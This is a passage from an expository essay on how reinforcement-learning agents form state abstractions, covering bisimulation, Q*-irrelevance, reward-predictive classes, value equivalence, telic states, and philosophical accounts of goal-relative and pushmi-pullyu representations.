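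Lehnert and colleagues scored each of the 21,147 possible partitions of nine states on a single task, once by the total reward of the policy it produced and once by how accurately it predicted rewards along random ten-step walks. They then tested the top 5% under each score on other tasks. They did this for three groups of tasks: column worlds, 100 random MDPs that shared a hidden three-class partition, and grids with different walls and goals. In all three groups, the partitions chosen for accurate prediction led to higher total reward on the new tasks than those chosen for high reward.

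The first two groups favour prediction by design, because all their tasks share a partition that satisfies the rule for changed rewards and transitions. The grids are a harder test, because merging any of their squares loses some information. Prediction still had an advantage on the grids, but it shrank when Lehnert and colleagues allowed only three classes.

*Reward-predictive* can also mean something weaker. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021) uses the same column example to argue for learning from reward prediction, but its network predicts only one number for each observation, the discounted reward that followed when the agent acted at random. Two squares at opposite ends of a corridor with the goal in the middle would have the same number, although the agent must walk in opposite directions. Accurate predictions of this kind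 do not prepare an agent for a new goal as bisimulation can.

An agent may also meet tasks that require different abstractions. Lehnert and colleagues generated 100 sequences of 20 nine-state tasks. One hidden three-class partition fitted 75% of the tasks and another fitted the rest, while rewards and the effects of actions varied. For each task, the agent could reuse a stored partition or add a new one. It knew each task's rewards and transitions, so the experiment tested which partitions are reusable, not how quickly an agent learns. The agent earned optimal rewards with only two partitions when it chose them by predictive accuracy, but needed at least four or five when it chose them by reward. With some settings, choosing by reward led it to store a new partition for almost every task.

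In the next experiment, the agent had to learn from experience in two mirror-image ten-by-ten mazes. Some versions added a light or dark background that switched at random, much like the wall colour in the five rooms. Others added one of three random colours in the right half of the maze. Each version had 200 states but needed only 100 classes. The agent spent 200 episodes in each of five tasks and learned a new abstraction after each of the first two. From the third task on, the reward-predictive agent reused these abstractions and learned faster, even when the maze was different. An agent that grouped states by Q\* values reused an abstraction only once, in a task identical to one it had already solved.

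Finally, Lehnert and colleagues compared reward-predictive classes with successor features on a simulated guitar. Successor features predict how often an agent will encounter each feature of its environment under a given policy, with later encounters discounted:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the same weighted sum of the successor features ψ gives the policy's action values. An agent can therefore evaluate its old policy under a new reward immediately, but it has to relearn ψ if its best policy or the transitions change. In the five rooms, successor features with one feature per room distinguish A from B because an agent that always opens visits C after A but not after B.

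A guitarist can play the same note at several positions on the fretboard. The agent first learned the scale C-D-E-F-G-A-B and then A-B-C-D-E-F-G, with a reward of −1 for each wrong note. The reward-predictive abstraction merges positions that produce the same note, which remains useful for any scale. In the run that Lehnert and colleagues show in detail, the agent with this abstraction could play the second scale after ten episodes. An agent that reused its successor features still made mistakes, because those features described the states that playing the first scale led to.

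### Abstractions for a distribution of tasks

If an agent knows roughly which tasks to expect, it can choose an abstraction that works for most of them. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Arumugam, Lehnert and Littman, 2018) studies an agent whose tasks are drawn from a fixed distribution. The tasks share the same states, actions and discount factor, but their rewards and transitions can differ. The agent samples some tasks and merges two states if a chosen rule would allow the merger in a large enough share of them.

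Suppose opening in B gives a reward of 9 in 99% of tasks and 0 in the other 1%. If we tolerate a 5% failure rate, the agent can merge rooms A and B under Q\*-irrelevance. It then opens in B every time. When it starts in B, this loses it a reward of 1 in the rare task, or 0.01 on average across tasks. If opening in B gave 0 in half of the tasks, the agent could not merge the rooms.

In a summary of the paper, Abel writes that if a rule preserves near-optimal behaviour in a single task, the extended version is guaranteed to do so on average over the distribution. An agent can still do badly in an individual task. The method needs an oracle, a procedure that correctly reports which pairs are safe to merge in each sampled task. Abel calls this assumption unrealistic and the experiments too simple to support substantial conclusions.

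The paper also addresses the problem that approximate similarity is not transitive. It considers only rules where, if state x can merge with y and y with z, x can also merge with z. An agent can compute the resulting partitions efficiently, and they have at most 2^|A| times as many classes as the smallest partition without the restriction, where |A| is the number of actions.

### Models that are correct only for some purposes

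Model-based agents can also discard detail that a later reward requires. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposes judging a model by the value updates it produces. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]

A model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies and a set of functions if it gives the same result as the environment for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets, even if it is wrong about everything else.

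The earlier false model of A and B, which gives a reward of 4.5 for opening, is an example. If the agent opens and v equals the original V\*, the model's update is 9, which is correct for both rooms. If v is 0 everywhere, the model's update is 4.5, but the correct updates are 0 in A and 9 in B.

Adding policies and functions v narrows the range of acceptable models. With all policies and functions, only the true environment is left. Setting v to 0 gives the expected reward for each action. Setting v to 1 in one state and 0 in all others then gives the probability of reaching that state.

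Grimm argues that an agent with limited capacity should model only what is useful for planning. He also argues that this principle explains the success of several systems, including MuZero, which uses a learned model to plan its moves in games. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that conventional model learning ignores how the agent will use the model, so the model may capture irrelevant aspects of the environment. But a new reward brings new value functions, and a value-equivalent model may be wrong for them, so having a model does not by itself prepare an agent for a change of reward.

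### Agents that pursue many goals

The more rewards an agent must handle, the less detail it can discard, even if it learns only values. If it needs exact Q\* values for every reward that is constant on the classes of some bisimulation, it cannot merge any two of those classes.

Take two states s and t from different classes and any action a. Let the reward be 1 for taking a in the class of s and 0 otherwise. All reward comes from that class, so no state has a higher value than s. Any other action in s gives no immediate reward and is worth at most γV\*(s), so a must be the best action there and Q\*(s, a) = V\*(s). Taking a in t also gives no immediate reward, so Q\*(t, a) is at most γV\*(s), which is less than Q\*(s, a). The two states therefore have different action values under this reward, and the agent has to separate them.

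Members of a class have equal values under all these rewards, so the agent never has to split a class. The coarsest partition that preserves Q\* for every reward in this family is therefore the bisimulation. In the five rooms, an agent that must handle every reward that ignores the wall colour needs all five classes, even if it never learns to predict the next state.

Its values also contain information about transitions. Opening in A is worth 0.9 if only opening in C gives a reward of 1, and 0 if only opening in B does. Together, these values show that opening in A leads to C and not to B.

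*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result from an agent's behaviour alone. It considers agents that choose actions based on a given goal, such as reaching a certain state. If such an agent is close enough to optimal on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities.

An agent's choice between two goals can reveal a probability. In room G, opening leads to B or C with equal probability, and suppose the agent can return to G as often as it likes. We ask it to open in G 100 times and let it choose between two goals: reach C at most k times, or reach C more than k times. A capable agent chooses the likelier goal, so its choice switches when k is near 50, and we can infer that the probability is about one half. The estimate is not exact because the agent may choose wrongly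 when the two goals are almost equally likely. The number of visits to C typically varies by about 5 in 100 attempts and 50 in 10,000, so the uncertain range shrinks from 5% of attempts to 0.5%.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) restates the assumptions of the original theorem: the environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe them fully and get from any state to any other, and the agent's policy is deterministic. For an agent that can achieve all goals of depth n, where depth measures how much planning a goal requires, the error in the reconstructed probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The paper extends the result to less general agents, partial observability and stochasticity.

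The result does not apply to agents with very short horizons. If every goal concerns only the next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not its probability of success. Suppose opening leads to C with some positive probability and leaving never does. An agent that wants to reach C opens whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so we can't infer the probability from its behaviour.

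The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent trained for one fixed reward, like the Q-learning agent in the five rooms. An agent needs to represent only the details that its goals can depend on. If all its goals concern rooms, it can handle them perfectly without representing the colour of a wall. The theorem shows that someone could extract the information in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it.

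### Abstractions without a reward

An agent can also form its classes before it knows any reward, but it then needs another rule to determine which differences matter. If bisimulation only dropped its reward condition, the coarsest partition would put all states in one class.

Misra and colleagues proposed such a rule in 2020 under the name *kinematic inseparability*. It merges two states if they satisfy a forward and a backward condition. The forward condition requires every action to lead from both states to the same next states with the same probabilities. The backward condition requires that arriving in one state gives the same information about the previous state and action as arriving in the other.

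In the five rooms, B and C satisfy the forward condition because both actions end the episode in either room. The backward condition separates them because an agent that has just arrived in B must have opened in E, while one that has just arrived in C must have opened in A. Red C and blue C satisfy both conditions. They are equally likely after the agent opens in A, so the colour gives no information about how the agent got there, and it doesn't affect what happens next.

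The forward condition implies the transition condition of bisimulation, so by the rule for changed rewards, the resulting classes form a bisimulation for every reward that is constant on them. But they don't suit every reward. If the agent later earned a bonus for leaving beside a red wall, it would need the colour it had discarded.

Kinematic inseparability also keeps some details that actions cannot affect. If a film plays on a wall, the current frame determines the next one, so states with different frames usually fail the forward condition. Bisimulation discards the film if the film never affects the reward. Kinematic inseparability keeps it because the definition doesn't use reward, so an agent could later learn to respond to a particular frame.

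An agent can instead discard the film without using a reward by training its encoder on inverse dynamics, which means inferring each action from the change it makes. The film does not help with this, because it continues in the same way whatever the agent does. But the encoder may also discard too much. In A and E, opening leads to another room and leaving ends the episode, so the encoder can infer the action from whether the episode has ended. In B, C and D, both actions end the episode, so no encoder can tell the actions apart. An encoder could therefore merge all five rooms and still infer the action as well as possible. With the original rewards, the agent would lose nothing, because opening is best everywhere. Once opening in B earns a reward of 0, the agent would need to open in A and leave in B, but it could not tell the two rooms apart.

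## Whether a model-free agent's state representation is relative to its goal

All the merging rules in Li, Walsh and Littman's scheme compare rewards, or values and actions that depend on rewards. It may therefore seem that a model-free agent represents the world only in relation to its goal. That conclusion combines four separate claims:

- The reward determines which distinctions the agent needs.
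- The agent draws only the distinctions it needs.
- The agent's states describe the world only in terms of its goal.
- The agent's states direct it towards what it should pursue.

A network can compute exact Q\* values even if its encoder keeps all ten states of the five-room example apart, so an agent may draw more distinctions than it needs. The other claims are still worth testing for an agent that does reach the coarsest partition.

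### Opposite rewards, same classes

Two calculations of our own can test whether the reward determines the necessary distinctions. In the first, we reverse the sign of every reward in the five rooms, which gives the agent the opposite goal. Opening in C now gives a reward of −10, and leaving gives −5 in D and −1 everywhere else.

The bisimulation classes stay the same, and this holds for more than sign reversal. Let f be any one-to-one function, which means that it never gives two different numbers the same output, and replace every expected reward R(s, a) with f(R(s, a)). Then

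f(R(s, a)) = f(R(t, a)) exactly when R(s, a) = R(t, a)

The change therefore does not affect which rewards are equal. The transition condition does not involve rewards, so the same partitions are bisimulations as before, and the coarsest bisimulation is unchanged.

The function has to be applied to expected rewards. If one state always gives a reward of 5 and another gives 0 or 10 with equal probability, both average 5. Squaring each reward as it arrives would make the averages 25 and 50, so the states would no longer match. Reversing the sign of each reward avoids this problem because it also reverses the sign of the average.

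Another one-to-one function swaps the rewards 10 and 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The best policy is then to leave every room except D, but the coarsest bisimulation still has the same five classes. Sign reversal also preserves the bisimulation metric, because the absolute difference between any two rewards stays the same, so A and B are 18 apart for both agents.

The Q\* classes do change. With reversed rewards, the optimal values are as follows.

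| Room | Q\*(open) | Q\*(leave) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | −1 | open |
| B | −9 | −1 | leave |
| C | −10 | −1 | leave |
| D | −9 | −5 | leave |
| E | −0.9 | −1 | open |

For the reversed agent, A merges with E instead of B. The original agent values opening in A or E by the most reward it can collect from the next room, which is 10 in C and 9 in B. The reversed agent minimizes the original reward, and the least it can collect is 1 in either room. Opening in A or E delays that reward by one step, which discounts it to 0.9.

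If we knew the environment and the size of every reward but not the sign, we could tell the two agents apart by their coarsest Q\* partitions but not by their bisimulation classes. Both agents could also use the same five-class encoder and learn different values from it. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) likewise allows that agents with different reward functions may share a state representation.

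The on-policy metric, which many of the deep-learning methods approximate, does not have this symmetry, because the two agents behave differently. For the original agent, which always opens, B and D are at distance 0. For the reversed agent, B and C are at distance 0, and so are A and E.

### Same behaviour, different classes

The second calculation changes the reward without changing what the agent should do. Designers sometimes add extra rewards to help an agent learn, a practice called reward shaping, but the additions can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

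γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 1 beside a red wall, 0 beside a blue wall and 0 in the terminal state. An agent that arrives beside a red wall receives an extra 0.9, and it loses 1 when it takes its next action. A loss one step later counts for only 0.9 as much, so the two cancel. Over a whole episode that starts in s₀, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

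Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total is −Φ(s) whatever the agent does. Under any policy, the value of every action in s therefore falls by Φ(s), which leaves all comparisons between actions and all optimal policies unchanged.

In red A, for example, opening gives an expected reward of 0 + 0.9 × ½ − 1 = −0.55. C has a shaped value of 9 beside a red wall and 10 beside a blue one, which averages 9.5. Opening in red A is worth −0.55 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 8, and leaving is worth 1 − 1 = 0. In blue A, opening is still worth 9 and leaving is still worth 1.

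Bisimulation and Q\*-irrelevance now both depend on the wall colour. Bisimulation separates all ten states. Q\*-irrelevance can still merge A with B when their walls are the same colour, which leaves eight classes. The next table compares the coarsest partitions under the three rewards. A room's letter covers both wall colours unless the table names one.

| Rule | Original rewards | Reversed rewards | Shaped rewards |
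|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D}, {E} | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D}, {E} | ten classes, one for each state |
| Q\*-irrelevance | {A, B}, {C}, {D}, {E} | {A, E}, {B}, {C}, {D} | eight: {red A, red B}, {blue A, blue B} and six single states |
| a\*-irrelevance | {A, B, D}, {C}, {E} | {A, E}, {B, C}, {D} | five: {red A, red B, red D}, {blue A, blue B, blue D, red C} and three single states |
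| π\*-irrelevance | {A, B, C, D, E} | {A, E}, {B, C, D} | {A, B, C, D, E} |

With the shaped rewards, the agent needs to know the wall colour to represent its values exactly, but not to act well. If it merged red A with blue A and weighted them equally, it would estimate the value of opening at 8.5 and of leaving at 0.5. Both estimates would be off by 0.5 in either state, but the agent would still open.

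The answer also depends on what counts as a goal. Agents with opposite goals can have the same bisimulation classes if a goal is a reward function. If a goal is instead a ranking of policies, the original and shaped agents have the same goal but different classes, because bisimulation and Q\* classes depend on the reward function rather than on the behaviour it makes optimal. Of the rules in the table, only π\*-irrelevance depends on optimal behaviour alone, and it is the only one under which planning with the merged states can produce a bad policy.

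### States derived from goals

The merging rules start with the states of an MDP and merge some of them based on reward. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) instead derive an agent's states from its goal, without assuming that there is a true set of states or a given reward function.

They define an experience as a finite sequence of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, they work with probability distributions over experiences, and they define a goal as a preference ordering of these distributions. Two distributions are equivalent if the agent considers each at least as good as the other. Equivalent distributions form a class, which Amir and colleagues call a "telic state", from the Greek word for an end or purpose. In symbols, if Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over experiences and ∼_g is equivalence under goal g, the telic states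 are

S_g = Δ(H) / ∼_g

Maximising expected reward is one possible goal. With that goal in the five rooms, opening in B belongs to the same telic state as opening in A and then in C, since both are worth 9. Starting in C, then opening with probability 8/9 and leaving with probability 1/9, also belongs to that state, because (8/9) × 10 + (1/9) × 1 = 9. Other goals can concern patterns instead of totals, as when an agent likes a certain observation only if it follows a certain action.

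Telic states therefore group possible courses of experience, whereas the earlier rules group situations. Amir and colleagues connect the two by letting the agent estimate its telic state from its history. The agent finds the distribution most likely to have produced that history and uses the distribution's class to choose its next action. They acknowledge that this discards information and that the resulting states may lack the Markov property.

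The agent learns by adjusting its policy to make experiences from a desired telic state more likely. It finds the distribution in that telic state that is closest to the one its current policy produces, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It then moves its policy towards that distribution. Suppose a left lever wins 80% of the time and a right lever 20%, and the agent pulls each equally often. If its goal is to win 80% of the time, the closest distribution with that win rate has it pulling the left lever 68% of the time, so it shifts its choices towards that rate.

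Our two tests give different results for telic states than for the merging rules. Reversing a preference does not change which distributions are equivalent, so agents with opposite goals have the same telic states and differ only in how they rank them. The telic states without their ranking therefore do not show what the agent wants. Shaping does not change which policies are equivalent if episodes run to the end, because all policies face the same chance of starting beside a red wall and shaping lowers their expected totals by the same amount. Telic states therefore follow the agent's preferences between policies more closely than Q\* or bisimulation classes do.

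Amir and colleagues applied the idea to rats in the odour-guided choice task that Song and colleagues also studied. They scored each rat's history by a weighted sum of three differences: large minus small rewards, short minus long delays, and right minus left choices. For each rat, they chose the weights that maximised this score. Compared with simulated rats that chose at random, the real rats had larger weights on reward size and delay but not on side. In the one rat shown in detail, reaction times were longer when the running score was higher.

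This analysis shows that the rats tended to obtain larger and earlier rewards. It does not show that they organised their experience by goal, because Amir and colleagues chose the score and fitted it to the rats' behaviour. Song and colleagues found that most rats did not merge equivalent trials, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory in which animals ignore every difference irrelevant to their goal. This finding does not refute the theory, because telic states concern whole courses of experience.

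A later version lets the classes depend on the agent's abilities as well. In *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024) consider an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line and can control their average and spread. Its goal is to end within 1 of position 2 and not within 1 of position −2. They sort its policies into three classes, according to whether the probability of ending near 2 is higher by at least 0.1, the probability of ending near −2 is higher by at least 0.1, or the two differ by less than that.

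The agent can change its policy only by a limited amount at a time. When the right-hand target moves to 2.5, no policy in the preferred class is within reach of the agent's starting policy. The algorithm then adds an intermediate class that the agent can reach first, and ranks it between the other two in the agent's preferences. Splitting a state therefore also changes the goal, and the representation depends on what the agent can do as well as on its original goal.

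Amir and colleagues also consider agents that cannot detect differences smaller than some ε in the probability of success. As with approximate bisimulation, this kind of similarity is not transitive, so it does not always divide distributions into classes. The example on the line avoids this problem by using fixed thresholds.

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. On this view, a thirsty person classes various objects as cups because they can all be used for drinking, not because they share some deeper similarity. Amir and colleagues conclude that the descriptive and evaluative sides of a world model arise together from a goal.

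Amir and colleagues give the example of six routes from home to a park. If someone only wants to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café form one state and the rest form another. Amir and colleagues say that agents construct such states instead of discovering them, and that the states need not approximate a true model of the environment. They present the theory as an extension of reward-based learning, not a refutation of it.

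However, someone who sorts the routes by whether they pass a café must already know which ones do. The goal determines that the café matters, but not where it is. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed, possibly imperfect model of its environment, and they set aside how it acquires that model. The 2024 theory likewise takes the sets of possible observations and actions as given. Telic states therefore depend on descriptive information that does not come from the goal. A Q-learning agent has no such model, so the theory does not directly explain how it forms its states.

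### Facts in a class chosen for its usefulness

Rusanen and colleagues argue for a less radical view and apply it directly to reinforcement learning. In their account, an algorithm's representations serve to find opportunities for successful action, and we should judge them by the reward they help to obtain, not by how faithfully they depict the world. They count value estimates as representations of this kind, along with forward models, which predict how the environment will respond to the agent's actions.

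Rusanen and colleagues direct this argument at enactivists, who explain much of cognition without mental representations. Some enactivists claim that a person can chase and grasp a swirling leaf without representing it. Rusanen and colleagues reply that enactivists think of representations too narrowly, as records of what the senses detect. Expected rewards depend on the organism as well as on the stimulus. Sugar is usually rewarding for a capuchin monkey but not for a cat, and it is more rewarding when the animal is hungry.

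Even so, a class that an agent forms because it is useful can carry factual information. The original agent's class {A, B} indicates that the agent is in room A or B, which is true or false regardless of the agent's goal. The reward influenced only which facts the agent keeps. If the agent is equally likely to be in any of the five rooms, identifying the room takes about 2.32 bits of information, and the four Q\* classes provide about 1.92 of them.

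Value estimates can also be accurate or inaccurate. Early in training, the Q-learning agent in the first section estimated the value of opening in red A at 2.25, although the true value was 9. The true value depends on the agent's rewards, but once those are fixed, it is a fact about what will happen if the agent opens and then acts optimally. Rusanen and colleagues accept that success in the physical world often requires the algorithm's environment to correspond well enough to the real one. For example, a robot hand has to take account of a leaf's location, size and distance.

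A better argument for goal-relative description is that what the members of a class have in common depends on the goal. The original agent groups rooms A and B because their actions have the same optimal values. Someone who did not know the reward function would have no obvious reason to group them. The Q\* classes in the combination-lock experiment depended on the goal in the same way.

This argument is weaker for bisimulation, whose classes also support a correct model of the movement between them. It also does not apply to every useful class. In Abel's hallway, a person measuring the floor could use the same coordinate as someone looking for the exit, so a goal can explain why an agent tracks a feature without being part of the feature itself. The claim that an agent's states describe the world only in terms of its goal is most plausible for Q\* classes that merge otherwise dissimilar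 situations, but even these classes carry information about where the agent is.

### Representations that both describe and direct

The remaining question is whether an agent's states direct it as well as inform it. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) distinguishes directive from descriptive representations with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopping list is directive because the contents of the grocery bag are wrong if they don't match it, while an inventory is descriptive because the list is wrong if it doesn't match the contents.

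Millikan argues that some representations both describe and direct, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen makes her food call, her chicks come and eat. The call describes because it does its job only if there is food, and it directs because its function is to bring the chicks to the food. It leads straight to action, so the chicks do not need to form a belief about food, combine it with a desire to eat and work out what to do.

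According to Millikan, a pushmi-pullyu representation is simpler than a description and a directive joined together. An animal can use a purely descriptive representation only by combining it with a goal, and a purely directive one only by combining it with facts. An animal with only these two kinds must therefore be able to reason from goals and facts to actions. A model-based agent resembles such an animal because it plans by combining transition probabilities with rewards. A model-free agent doesn't plan this way, so it is a more natural candidate for pushmi-pullyu representations.

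An encoder's output does not by itself determine what the agent should do. In the five rooms, the original agent and the reversed one could use the same five-class encoder. In B, they would receive the same vector, but the original agent would open and the reversed one would leave, because they compute different values from it.

Action values fit Millikan's description better. They describe, because Q-learning corrects estimates that disagree with what happens. They also direct, because the agent takes the action with the highest value without consulting a separate goal. But a single value does not direct the agent by itself. If opening is worth 9, the agent opens when leaving is worth 1 and leaves when leaving is worth 10. Even the full list of values directs the agent only together with a rule for using it. In B, C and D, where both actions end the episode, the reversed agent could use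 the original agent's list by choosing the lowest value instead of the highest.

Millikan's account allows for this, because it defines what a representation describes or directs partly by how other parts of the system use it. She discusses evidence that honeybees mark the location of nectar on an inner map after watching another bee's dance. If a bee uses the mark only to fly to the nectar, it is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation. She also counts a representation as pushmi-pullyu if its only immediate function is to produce another one.

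By this standard, the encoder's output directs action if the agent uses it only to compute action values that directly guide its choices. The same output would not necessarily do so in an agent that also used it to predict the next state or to learn new tasks. We therefore cannot tell whether a representation directs action from the partition alone, because that depends on the rest of the agent.

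Q-learning complicates this because it also uses action values as predictions when updating other estimates, and it can make those updates from stored memories without acting. If a pushmi-pullyu representation must always describe the world and direct action at the same time, an action value in Q-learning is not a perfect example.

The training method matters too, because Millikan derives a representation's function from its history, roughly from the past effects that explain why things of its type continue to exist. Training a DQN favours changes that reduce errors in its predicted values, which suggests a descriptive function. PPO favours actions that turned out better than expected, so its policy network is closer to the hen's call. But a DQN's designers also choose its architecture and training because the resulting agent earns reward, so its values arguably have a directive function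 as well.

Even if these representations direct the agent, they can still be about things outside it. Millikan (2002), in *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, argues that even the most primitive representations mostly concern things at a distance from the organism, and that they describe facts as well as direct behavior. A hen's food call is about food, although chicks respond to it because they need to eat. An agent's states can therefore direct it without describing the world only in terms of its goal.

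In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if teleosemantic theories treat simple representations as pushmi-pullyu, they must treat all representations that way, which removes one of the main reasons for introducing the category. These theories, which include Millikan's, explain what representations mean by their biological functions. If Artiga is right, classifying action values as pushmi-pullyu would not distinguish a model-free agent from any other.

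Ward (2026) sets a stricter test for directive representations, which in his view help explain how a system achieves a particular outcome when conditions vary. A directive state must therefore help bring about an outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour. He concludes that we should attribute such states much more sparingly.

The Q-learning agent in the five rooms seems to fail this test. It estimates the value of each action in each state, and none of these estimates represents reaching C by whatever means are available. Suppose the effects of the two actions in A were swapped, so that leaving gave no immediate reward and led to C, while opening gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent would keep opening until experience changed its estimates. An agent that received "reach C" as a separate input and could plan a new route once it knew of the change would be a stronger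 candidate for representing a goal. By Ward's standard, the Q-learning agent's values can guide its actions without representing a goal.
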